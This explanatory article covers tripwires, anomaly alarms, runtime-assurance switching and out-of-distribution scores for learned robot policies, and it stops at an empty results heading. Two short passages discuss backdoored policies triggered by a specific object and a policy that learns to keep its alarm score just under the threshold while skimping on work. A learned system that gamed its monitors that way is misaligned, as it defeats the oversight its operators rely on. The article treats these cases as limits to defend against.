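# Tripwires and anomaly alarms for learned robot behaviour

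## Learned robot policies and the parts of an alarm

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers wrote this program by hand for older industrial robots. Many newer robots instead use a neural network that learned its movements from recordings of people doing the task. Even when the hardware is working properly, the network can produce movements that don't suit the situation if the lighting changes or an object lies at an angle that nobody demonstrated. An anomaly alarm is a second program that runs alongside the policy and looks for such failures. A tripwire is an alarm with a preset condition and an automatic response, usually stopping the robot.

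The word "tripwire" comes from the factory floor. *Methods of Machine Safeguarding*, a guide from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, describes a tripwire cable that runs near a machine's danger area. An operator pulls the cable to stop the machine and must reset it by hand before the machine can restart. The word entered software in November 1992 with Tripwire, a program that compares a computer's files with stored fingerprints. Kim and Spafford explain in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (1993) that the program is named after trap files laid out for snooping intruders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later applied the word to automatic checks on advanced AI.

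### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the standard way to learn a policy from demonstrations. A person performs the task while a recorder stores the observation oₜ (camera images, joint positions) and the person's action aₜ at every time step t. Training then adjusts the network π to maximise the sum of log π(aₜ | oₜ) over all recorded pairs. This makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, but the sum does not measure whether the task was completed.

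Learning from demonstrations works surprisingly well on little data. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a two-armed rig built for under $20,000. A person moves two small leader arms, two larger arms copy them, and the rig records four camera views and the joint positions 50 times a second. Fifty demonstrations, about ten minutes of data, were enough to train policies that slotted a battery or opened a condiment cup in 80–90% of attempts. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, extends the idea to a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. VLAs cover more tasks, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists many things that still disrupt them, including the pose of an object, the light in the room and the wording of the instruction.

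Nearly all current policies of either kind predict several actions at a time. An action chunk is a sequence of k future actions that the policy computes from one observation, oₜ. The robot carries out the first n actions, takes a new observation and predicts again. With k = 20 and n = 10, successive chunks overlap by ten time steps, and an alarm can compare the older and newer plans for those steps. At 50 steps a second, ten actions last a fifth of a second, during which new camera images cannot change the plan. A rollout is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and most alarm rates are based on the number of rollouts, whatever their length.

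### Why small errors grow

A robot policy's actions affect what it sees next. This breaks the usual machine learning assumption that the cases a model meets in use come from the same source as its training examples, each independent of the last. If an arm grips a towel two centimetres too far in, the next image shows the towel hanging in a way that no demonstrator ever produced, so the network's next action is more likely to be wrong too.

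*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on the mistakes of a policy trained by imitation, which it credits to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visited, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, one would expect Tε of them. But a mistake at step t can spoil all the T − t steps that remain, so the total can grow as T²ε. For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 100. Quadratic growth is the worst case, though it does occur in some problems. The paper's remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far. If the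 expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T. Zhao and colleagues did not use DAgger for ALOHA because such labelling takes time and feels unnatural to a person working through leader arms.

With continuous movement, error can grow faster than quadratically. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, compare a policy's imitation error along the demonstrator's path with the distance between that path and the one the policy follows when it is in control. They call the compounding exponential when, over T steps, that distance exceeds the imitation error by a factor on the order of C^T, for some C above 1. This can happen even in a system that settles by itself after a push, because a slightly wrong policy that keeps correcting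 can destabilise it. They prove that in such a system, executing actions in long enough chunks prevents exponential compounding. In a system that does not settle by itself, no change to the learning algorithm is sure to help, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the data include recoveries.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that on Libero-10, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, a policy predicting one action at a time succeeded in 19.8% of rollouts and a chunked policy in 88.7%. Researchers disagree about the reason. Zhao and colleagues argued that chunks shorten the task, since the policy makes k times fewer predictions. Lazzati and colleagues tested a policy that makes a new prediction at every step,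 but from an observation several steps old. This doesn't reduce the number of predictions, yet the policy succeeded in 86.8% of rollouts on the same suite. They argue that the older observation dates from before the error had grown, and so looks more like the training data. This doesn't fully explain the benefit of chunking, because on a harder task, hanging up a tool, the delayed policy succeeded in 51.6% of rollouts and the chunked policy in 75.2%. They attribute the remaining difference to an averaging effect among the different delays that a chunked policy learns.

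Chunking slows the drift but doesn't stop it. When the robot executes k actions per chunk, Lazzati and colleagues' worst-case factor for a task of H steps falls from 2^H to (k+1)^(H/k), which is still enormous for long tasks and short chunks. The bounds are much smaller for arms that take absolute position commands, as ALOHA's do: about H² without chunks and H²/k with them. In both cases, a barely visible deviation early in a rollout can become unrecoverable later, which is the reason to monitor the policy while it runs.

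### An arm that folds towels

Suppose a robot arm in a hotel laundry makes 400 rollouts a day and tries to fold one towel in each. If 2% of the rollouts fail, the arm spoils 8 towels a day and folds the other 392 correctly.

A rollout can have four kinds of problem, each of which can occur without the other three: the input is unusual, the behaviour is unusual, the task fails, or the arm does something dangerous. Discussions of alarms often don't distinguish between them.

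A guest's orange beach towel turns up among the white ones a robot is folding. No demonstration contained anything like it, so the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data behind the policy or the alarm. The robot still folds it well with its usual movements. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility of such successes as an objection to alarms that only measure how far an input lies from the training data.

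Many current policies sample their actions from a learned distribution, so they will occasionally produce rare but sound movements. For example, an arm folding a plain white towel may start at the far corner, which it does perhaps once in a thousand rollouts, and still fold the towel neatly.

On the next white towel, the last fold lands three centimetres off. The towel counts as spoiled, although neither the images nor the arm's movements stand out from those of a good rollout, and nobody is at risk.

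Then a worker leans in to take the pile of folded towels, as workers did in many of the demonstrations, and the arm makes its usual return swing at full speed, passing a hand's breadth from her face. The scene and the movement are both familiar, and the arm has folded the towel.

An alarm's designer has to decide whether it should detect task failure or danger before counting its correct and false alarms. An alarm that sounds at the swing past the worker's face is false if the aim is to detect spoiled towels, but it may be the only alarm that day that mattered if the aim is to detect danger. Agia and colleagues score alarms against task failure, which is a natural choice when successes are easy to label, but the resulting detection rate is only indirect evidence about danger.

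### From signal to response

An alarm starts from a signal, such as camera images, planned movements, motor currents or the network's internal values. From the signal it computes an anomaly score, a number that should rise as things depart from normal. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold, which triggers an automatic or human response. At each timestep, the alarm can use only the history so far to predict whether the rest of the rollout will go wrong.

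Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues built, has all the parts of an alarm. One of its two detectors uses the overlap between successive action chunks as its signal. The score measures how much the newer plan differs from the older one, added up since the start of the rollout. To set the threshold, they recorded the final scores of successful rollouts and chose a value that only a small share δ of them exceeded. This is a form of conformal calibration, which bounds the false-alarm rate on new rollouts of the same kind. When the score crosses the threshold, Sentinel issues a warning and execution stops. If the laundry chose δ = 5%, it would accept up to about 20 needless stops a day among its 392 good towels.

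An alarm can miss a failure because of a fault at any point in this chain. The signal may contain no evidence of the failure, as when the camera cannot see the gripper, or the score may be insensitive to evidence that is there. The threshold may be too high. Even if all three work, the robot may stop only after the towel has reached the floor.

The response to an alarm also has to be designed. Stopping suits a robot that folds towels, but an arm holding a pan of hot oil over someone is still dangerous after it stops. Many systems therefore pass control to a simpler fallback behaviour, such as retreating to a rest position. Process plants usually place a warning ahead of the automatic trip, so that an operator can correct the condition before an expensive shutdown. The design must also cover how the machine restarts. OSHA requires a manual reset for tripwire cables because a worker who has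 let go of the cable may still be in danger. Similarly, a robot's score dropping back below the threshold is weak evidence of safety.

### What the measures reward

The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm sounds at least once. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it sounds at least once. Balanced accuracy is (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2, which weights failures and successes equally, however rare failures are. Detection time is the time step at which the alarm first sounds in a failed rollout.

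The following results compare four alarms for the towel-folding arm over one day. Three of the alarms are useless for prevention. Plain accuracy is the share of all 400 rollouts that an alarm classifies correctly.

| Alarm | Failures caught (of 8) | False alarms (of 392) | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sounds at the first step | 8 | 392 | 50% | 2% | First step |
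| Never sounds | 0 | 0 | 50% | 98% | None |
| Inspects the towel at the last step | 8 | 0 | 100% | 100% | Last step |
| An imperfect working alarm | 6 | 20 | 85% | 94.5% | Mid-rollout |

The alarm that always sounds immediately has a perfect detection rate and the best possible detection time, but its false alarms would shut down the laundry. The final inspection is perfect on every measure that ignores time, but it finds failures too late to prevent damage to the towels. Because failures are rare, plain accuracy ranks an alarm that never sounds above the working one. A reader who sees only one of these figures in a paper on robot alarms therefore needs at least the detection rate, false-alarm rate and detection time together.

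A false-alarm rate that looks negligible per step can be unacceptably high per rollout. If an alarm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sounding wrongly at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it sounds at least once in a good rollout of 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Counting by rollout can also make alarms look slightly better than they are. Agia and colleagues count a detection if the warning comes at any step of a rollout that fails, so a chance alarm at step 10 counts as detecting an unrelated slip at step 800. Average detection time covers only the failures that the alarm caught, so an alarm that catches only blatant early failures will seem fast.

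### How departures show themselves

A departure can show up in one signal but not another, so it helps to sort departures by what an observer would see.

Some failures are jerky or contradictory. For example, the arm might reach for the left corner of a towel, then the right, then the left again. Agia and colleagues say that a sound policy may go round an obstacle on either side but should not jitter between the two. They want such erratic behaviour caught as fast as possible, since it knocks things over and leaves the robot in positions that are hard to recover from.

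A policy can also pursue the wrong goal confidently. For example, an arm folding laundry might smoothly fold a worker's jacket and add it to the pile. Successive action chunks agree with one another, so an alarm that compares them does not go off. Detecting the mistake requires some knowledge of the intended task.

Stalling can be just as consistent, with the arm hovering over the towel while the policy outputs nearly the same command again and again. But stillness alone is weak evidence of failure. Lazzati and colleagues found that people demonstrating how to open a drawer stopped for several steps at the handle before pulling, perhaps to make sure of the grip. A policy that has learned the task properly will pause there too, so an alarm for stalling needs to allow for it.

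Agia and colleagues class both stalling and pursuing the wrong goal as failures of progress, which take longer to recognise and, in their view, need no immediate intervention. That seems right when the robot is handling towels, but it is less convincing when the wrong goal is itself harmful, such as when an arm smoothly carries a knife to the wrong place.

A policy can also switch behaviour suddenly because somebody has planted a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only with a certain trigger, such as a particular red mug on the table. Every rollout is ordinary until the mug appears. The rollouts used to set the alarm's threshold contained no mug, so they don't show what the policy does when one is present. The movements after the switch may also be as smooth as those before it.

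Abnormal behaviour is hardest for an alarm to detect when training has pushed the policy to look normal. Suppose training rewards the towel-folding arm for speed and penalises it whenever the alarm sounds. The policy might learn to fold properly, or it might learn to skimp on every towel while keeping the score just below the threshold. A good enough signal has a fair chance of revealing an accidental failure, because accidental failures aren't selected to keep the score low. But the alarm penalty favours behaviour that does keep it low, so a quiet alarm is weaker evidence of normal behaviour than it was on the rollouts used to calibrate it.

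## Fixed limits and the switch to a safe controller

The simplest robot alarms compare a measured quantity with a limit that an engineer set in advance. They need no training data, and they work the same way regardless of why the policy misbehaves. An arm that exceeds its speed limit sets off the alarm whether the cause is an odd camera image or a planted backdoor, as long as the policy cannot change the limit.

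### Limits on movement and force

A limit checker for a robot arm usually covers joint position, speed, workspace and force. Sensors measure the angle of each joint, which has a permitted range. The checker calculates speed from the change in the angles between readings. It also uses the angles to calculate where the gripper is and checks whether that position is inside an allowed region. It gets the force from motor currents or a sensor at the wrist. The anomaly score is the measured value itself, and the threshold is usually constant.

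When a command exceeds a limit, the checker can either clamp the command to the limit or trip and stop the arm. If the policy commands 0.9 m/s and the limit is 0.5 m/s, a clamp sends 0.5 m/s to the motors and the work continues. Clamping spoils less of the robot's work, but unless somebody logs the clamped commands, nobody will find out that the policy has started to command 0.9 m/s at every step.

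ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision has one part for the robot and another for its integration into a workplace. The first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers emergency and protective stops, speed-limit monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and monitored standstill, which checks that a stopped arm stays still. It allows for both mechanical stops and software limits on the robot's range. For work near people, it adds power and force limiting, as well as speed and separation monitoring, which adjusts the arm's speed according to its distance from a person. The revision avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be collaborative, and an arm that is harmless when holding a towel may injure someone when holding scissors.

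According to the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, the second part sorts safety functions into required ones (such as the emergency stop), conditional ones (such as monitored standstill) and optional ones. IDEC, which makes safety switches, says the revision also divides robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, and matches the safety level to the class.

The standard also covers how reliable the limiting equipment must be. The controls company KEBA lists three ways to meet the revised minimum in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*. Two rely on a design that tolerates a single fault. The third caps dangerous failures of the safety function at 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous running. This figure covers only breakdowns of the limiter, so even a limiter that never fails can let the arm hit someone too hard if its speed limit is set too high.

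The standard applies to workplaces closed to the public, so it could cover an arm in a hotel's basement laundry. ISO excludes service robots in places open to the public, so the standard would not cover a robot handing towels to guests at the pool.

### Timers that trip on silence

A watchdog timer detects when a signal stops arriving. It counts down from a preset time, and each new message resets it. If it reaches zero, it triggers a response. Suppose the camera program sends 50 messages a second and the watchdog allows 100 milliseconds. The timer then trips after about five missing messages. In that time, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm without fresh images.

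Regular messages can still carry bad data. A frozen camera program that sends the same picture 50 times a second will keep resetting the timer. Engineers therefore add a time stamp or counter from the camera itself, and check that the values are plausible. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recommend checking for missing "heartbeat" signals and for readings outside a reasonable range. They apply these checks to the safety system's own inputs, because a collision-avoidance system with a failed navigation unit could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground.

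A robot's response to a lost signal needs as much thought as the timer that detects the loss. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot's remote-control connection reportedly failed during a demonstration. NDTV (2026) reported that the robot fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to restrain it and struggled to power it down. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) also reported a lost connection, and attributed the movements to a technical malfunction, not to the robot acting independently. RIA Novosti (2026), relying on a visitor's video, gave no cause. NDTV and Pulse Nigeria both reproduce social-media posts about the lost connection, and neither quotes the manufacturer, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

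If the link did fail, a watchdog could have detected the lost signal within a fraction of a second. It would then have needed one fallback for a standing robot and another for a robot already on its back. The staff would also have needed a stop that did not depend on the same link. None of the three reports specifies which of these the robot had.

### A rule over time and its margin

Some requirements concern timing. For example, a rule might allow an arm to be moving fast when a hand comes near, provided it slows down promptly. Signal temporal logic is a notation for such rules. *Video2STL* (2026), a paper on robot learning, credits the notation to Maler and Nickovic (2004). The notation's two main operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"), each with an optional time window.

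Suppose the laundry adopts the rule that whenever a hand is less than 0.5 m from the gripper, the gripper's speed must fall to 0.25 m/s or below within 0.3 seconds. With d for the distance and v for the speed, the rule is:

G ( d < 0.5 → F[0, 0.3] v ≤ 0.25 )

A monitor can compute a margin for this rule at any time. The margin is positive if the arm kept the rule and negative if the arm broke it, and its size shows by how much. "Eventually" takes the highest value in its window, and "always" takes the lowest. "If a hand is near, then slow down" is equivalent to "no hand is near, or the arm slows down", and "or" takes the larger of its two values. Metres and metres per second can't be compared directly, so the laundry divides the difference between each measurement and its limit by that limit: (d − 0.5)/0.5 for distance and (0.25 − v)/0.25 for speed.

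| Time (s) | d (m) | v (m/s) | Distance value | Best speed value in next 0.3 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The arm reaches 0.20 m/s at 0.5 seconds and stays there. The lowest number in the last column is 0.2, so the arm met the rule with a 20% margin. If it had braked a tenth of a second later, its speed at 0.5 seconds would have been 0.30 m/s. It would have missed the deadline triggered when the hand came within range at 0.2 seconds, and the margin would have been −0.1. That value comes from the hand's distance, because a hand 5 cm farther away at 0.2 seconds would not have triggered the deadline.

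A tripwire based on a rule with a deadline may detect a violation only after it has happened. When the hand comes within range at 0.2 seconds, the monitor may have to wait until 0.5 seconds to establish whether the arm has complied. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) defines a rule's horizon as the number of future time steps needed to evaluate it. To prevent a violation, the monitor has to predict the arm's speed over that horizon or trip on an earlier sign, such as a failure to start braking.

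The rule also needs a measurement of d. A laser scanner can supply one, but a camera image has to go through a learned model first. For this case, *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compares a monitor that estimates the current quantities and builds up the history itself with one that estimates the margins of the rule's parts directly. On a simulated-style benchmark of pedestrians at a crossroads, the first gave tighter guaranteed bounds over short windows, and the second gave bounds up to four times tighter over long ones. Both base the fixed rule on a learned estimate, so errors in that estimate carry over to the alarm.

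### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

An alarm that detects a violation still needs something to take over. In the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier, a simple controller that engineers have verified in advance stands by while a better but untrusted one does the work. Engineers call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance. With a learned policy, each control cycle runs as follows:

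1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the robot would reach by carrying it out.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the robot safe from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback.
5. The fallback keeps control until the robot meets a condition for release.

The third step matters most because a monitor that waits until the system breaks a safety constraint switches too late. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no constraint from states in which the controller can also keep the system from breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash.

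An arm moving towards a wall at speed v, with a reaction delay τ and maximum braking a, needs a distance of vτ + v²/2a to stop. With τ = 0.05 seconds and a = 5 m/s², that is 15 cm at 1 m/s and 50 cm at 2 m/s. A fixed keep-out line 15 cm from the wall would therefore leave just enough room to stop at 1 m/s but far too little at 2 m/s.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance and store them as a region, or have the monitor simulate the fallback from the robot's current state during operation. With a stored region, the runtime check needs little computation, but for complicated machines the calculation tends to leave out many recoverable states, so the switch acts too early. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

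This approach has saved lives when the untrusted controller was a human. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers deliberately made it switch late. Based on a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable, they decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds remaining.

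In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested how far ahead the monitor must look, using a wheeled robot meant for delivering parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path, and the monitor checked it every 50 milliseconds. The fallback was a simple path-following controller in two versions, one slow with a large recoverable region and one fast with a smaller region. Certifying each version took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The researchers then injected faults to drive the robot off course.

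In a simulation that used the same equations as the certification, predicting one step ahead kept all 4,000 runs within the limit. On the real robot, predicting one or five steps ahead failed in every configuration, and the worst deviation with one step was 11.44 m. With ten steps, the robot broke the limit only in two of the three tests that combined both fallbacks, and with fifteen, every deviation stayed below 0.69 m. The proof holds only if the robot moves as its equations predict, but real wheels slip. The extra steps are a safety margin that the researchers found by testing, so the guarantee on the real robot is partly empirical.

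They also used a behaviour-cloned network, trained on recordings of manual driving, to control the robot, with a prediction horizon of twelve steps. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. This shows that the switch can work with a learned policy, but three runs are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

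The equations for this robot track only two errors, its sideways distance from the path and its error in heading. Nobody has a description of a crumpled towel that is as compact. Engineers could plausibly certify that a fallback stops the laundry arm before it reaches a person, but not that it recovers a failing fold. Simplex is therefore better suited to preventing danger than to preventing task failure. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) also notes that engineers must design a new switching rule for each system.

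The fallback controller no longer always has to be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. They prove that the whole system is safe even though either controller may sometimes output an unsafe command. The checks require more computation while the robot is moving, when a late result can be as bad as a wrong one.

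If the monitor returns control to the policy as soon as the state is safe again, the policy may repeat the same mistake, causing control to switch back and forth. A latched switch avoids this by waiting for a release condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design as one in which the fallback keeps control permanently. The paper's own design returns control to the neural network and retrains it after it issues unsafe commands.

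Another remedy is to replace the hard switch with a filter that changes each unsafe command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues favour such filters for their smooth output, but Jäger and colleagues argue that a filter can also chatter near the edge of the safe region, where small fluctuations turn its constraint on and off.

A large advantage of runtime assurance for learned policies is that the monitor and fallback do not depend on how the policy works, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof after each retraining. This is presumably why *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, treats runtime enforcement as a practical complement to testing while complete verification of learned systems remains infeasible.

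### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Stopping is a good fallback only if the robot is safe at rest, as a wheeled robot on an empty pavement usually is. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues have it fly in a circle instead. For a spacecraft, they use a safe orbit.

A walking robot is in a similar position to the aeroplane. Mid-step, its weight may be ahead of the foot on the ground, so locking the joints would make it topple and cutting the power would make it collapse. A better fallback is to put the other foot down, steady the body and then crouch, but this needs power, working balance sensors and a second or two. If a power or sensor failure set off the alarm, this fallback may fail too. The robot may therefore need several fallbacks, the last being the least harmful way to fall. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviews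 121 studies and lists control that copes with hardware failures and falls among the recent trends, but finds that research has been slow to adopt the relevant safety standards.

Stopping can be dangerous even when the robot is bolted to the floor. After a power cut, brakes can hold an arm's joints in place while a gripper that needs power to squeeze drops a heavy load. An arm that stops while pressing a person's hand against a table may keep pressing. The designer has to choose between cutting power, holding position and backing away, and the right choice depends on what the gripper is holding and whether anyone is underneath. ISO's 2025 revision has separate clauses for power loss, position holding and movement without drive power.

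An unwanted recovery can also do harm. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so the system does not start a recovery during landing or mid-air refuelling.

### Voting between channels

A channel is a complete path from a sensor to a trip signal. Running several channels and requiring some number of them to agree changes the rates of both false trips and missed dangers. Suppose the channels err independently, and each one trips falsely in 1% of harmless rollouts and misses 5% of dangerous ones.

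| Rule for tripping | False trips | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% |

With the either-of-two rule, the system misses only if both channels miss, so the miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A false trip in either channel trips the system, so the false-trip rate is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Requiring both channels to agree makes misses more common and false trips rarer. With two of three, the system misses if at least two channels miss, which gives a miss rate of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%. The same formula with a 1% false-trip rate per channel gives a system false-trip rate of about 0.03%.

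Two-of-three voting gives fewer needless stops and fewer misses than a single channel, but it needs two more channels. If the laundry arm makes 392 harmless rollouts a day, either-of-two voting causes about eight needless stops a day, while two-of-three causes about one every nine days. Either-of-two still has the fewest misses, which may matter more when the arm could crush someone's hand.

These figures depend heavily on the monitors failing independently. Two monitors fed by one camera do not, because glare or a smear on the lens can blind both at once. Suppose this happens in 1% of dangerous rollouts. If each monitor still misses 5% in total and their other misses are unrelated, the either-of-two rule misses about 1.16%, over four times the calculated 0.25%. A third monitor on the same camera could not bring the figure below 1%, but a force sensor or a light curtain might. Shared power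 supplies, shared software and, when the monitors are learned models, shared training data cause the same problem.

Periodic testing finds failures that would otherwise build up unnoticed. Operators soon notice a broken motor because the arm moves badly, but a trip channel may go months without a dangerous event, and during that time a stuck relay looks the same as a working one. If a channel develops such a hidden fault on average once in 100,000 hours and engineers test it every T hours, the chance that it has failed when needed averages roughly T/200,000. Yearly testing gives about 4%, which would nearly double the 5% miss rate in the example, and monthly testing gives about 0.4%. The test has to cover the whole channel from the sensor to the brake, because testing only the software would miss the stuck relay.

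### Wrong acts within every limit

Fixed limits restrict how a robot moves, but a robot can do many wrong things without moving unusually. Jäger and colleagues' robot could stay within 40 cm of a path to the wrong house and leave the parcel there. The monitor would not intervene, because it measures the robot's distance from whatever path the robot has received.

A robot arm in the laundry could likewise pour bleach into the fabric softener drawer. The bottles weigh the same, and the arm handles either one at the same speed, with the same force and inside the same workspace. An engineer could write a rule against this, but only by anticipating the mistake and finding a signal that distinguishes bleach from softener.

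## Detecting unfamiliar observations

An engineer can record camera and joint-sensor data during successful rollouts and set an alarm to sound when a new observation doesn't resemble those recordings. This is an alternative to writing a rule for each mistake. If the laundry's recordings only show a blue softener bottle in the gripper, a white bleach bottle should stand out even though nobody wrote a rule about bleach.

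Such an alarm needs no examples of failure. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that failures are too varied to collect. They trained one policy to put a square nut on a peg. In different rollouts, it dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted in several ways, or never picked it up. A classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the rest. But recordings of success already exist, because the policy learned from them. The team, mostly at Toyota Research Institute, built FAIL-Detect and used it to compare nine scores.

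The alarm compares features, which are numbers that a neural network called an encoder computes from each image. Comparing raw images pixel by pixel would not work well, since a slight change in lighting alters nearly every pixel. FAIL-Detect uses the encoder that the policy learned during its own training. It combines the features from all cameras with the robot's joint readings into one list of numbers, the observation o. This list has 274 entries for the simplest simulated tasks and 6,732 for wiping up a spill with two real robot arms.

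### Distance to the nearest cluster

The simplest score measures how far a new observation lies from the familiar ones. Xu and colleagues took their version, PCA-kmeans, from earlier work on fleets of robots. It first projects the training observations onto their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. A clustering algorithm then sorts the projected points into 64 groups and finds the centre c₁, …, c₆₄ of each. With P for the projection, the score of a new observation is its distance to the nearest centre:

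score(o) = min over k of ‖P(o) − cₖ‖

For the laundry arm, one cluster might hold observations of the gripper closing on the towel's edge, and another those from just after the first fold. An observation of an orange towel would probably lie some distance from all 64 centres.

Plain distance has the weakness of treating every direction alike. Suppose the towel's drape varies a lot between good rollouts but the gripper's height hardly varies. A difference of two units in drape is routine, while the same difference in height may mean the gripper has missed the towel, yet both add equally to the score. The projection can make this worse if it drops the directions in which the demonstrations barely varied, because an anomaly confined to those directions then adds nothing to the score.

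### The error in copying a random network

Random network distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change, so its output is an arbitrary but fixed function of its input. Training adjusts the predictor network f to reproduce the target's output on data from successful rollouts. The score is the error that remains:

score(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖²

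The target's output has no meaning in itself and only has to be complicated enough that the predictor can't work out the whole function from a few examples. The predictor then copies it well on observations like those in training, and usually badly on others. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), RND began as a way to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, where a large error marks a situation the learner has not visited before.

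In FAIL-Detect, both networks receive the planned actions as well as the observation, so an ordinary scene paired with an odd plan can also raise the score. A predictor that is too small makes large errors even on familiar input, so Römer and colleagues make theirs slightly larger than the target network. The error can still be small on a new input if the predictor happens to extrapolate correctly.

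### Mapping an observation back to noise

Many robot policies produce actions by flow matching, in which a network learns to move random noise along a path to a realistic action. Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, applies the same technique to observations but in the opposite direction, from observation to noise.

Training takes an observation o from a successful demonstration and draws a noise vector z, each entry of which comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then picks a random point on the straight line between them, oₛ = o + s(z − o), with s between 0 and 1. From oₛ and s, the network f learns to output the direction from observation to noise, z − o. To score a new observation, the alarm starts at o and follows the network's directions from s = 0 to s = 1. It ends at an estimated noise vector ẑ, and the score is its squared length:

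score(o) = ‖ẑ‖²

If the observation is familiar, ẑ should look like ordinary noise, which rarely lies far from zero. The score is named after the logarithm of the noise's probability density, which equals a constant minus ‖ẑ‖²/2, so a longer ẑ is less probable. If a single sensor's readings in good rollouts follow a bell curve around 10 with variance 1, the flow effectively subtracts 10. A reading of 11 then maps to 1 and scores 1, while a reading of 14 maps to 4 and scores 16.

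A trained flow can also give the probability of the observation itself, which Xu and colleagues tested as a separate score. Computing this probability requires adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the way, which is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) write in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* that such models often give anomalous images a higher likelihood than normal ones.

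To save time, Xu and colleagues replace the whole path with a single step, ẑ = o + f(o, 0). *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses this one-step form of logpZO. The shortcut changes what the score measures. At s = 0 the network receives only the observation, not the noise vector paired with it in training. Its best prediction is therefore the average of z − o over all possible noise, which is −o because the noise averages zero. A perfectly trained network would map every familiar observation to exactly zero, so the score is the network's error. One-step logpZO is therefore closely related to RND, since both measure how badly a network performs on new input after learning a task only on familiar input.

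### FAIL-Detect's results

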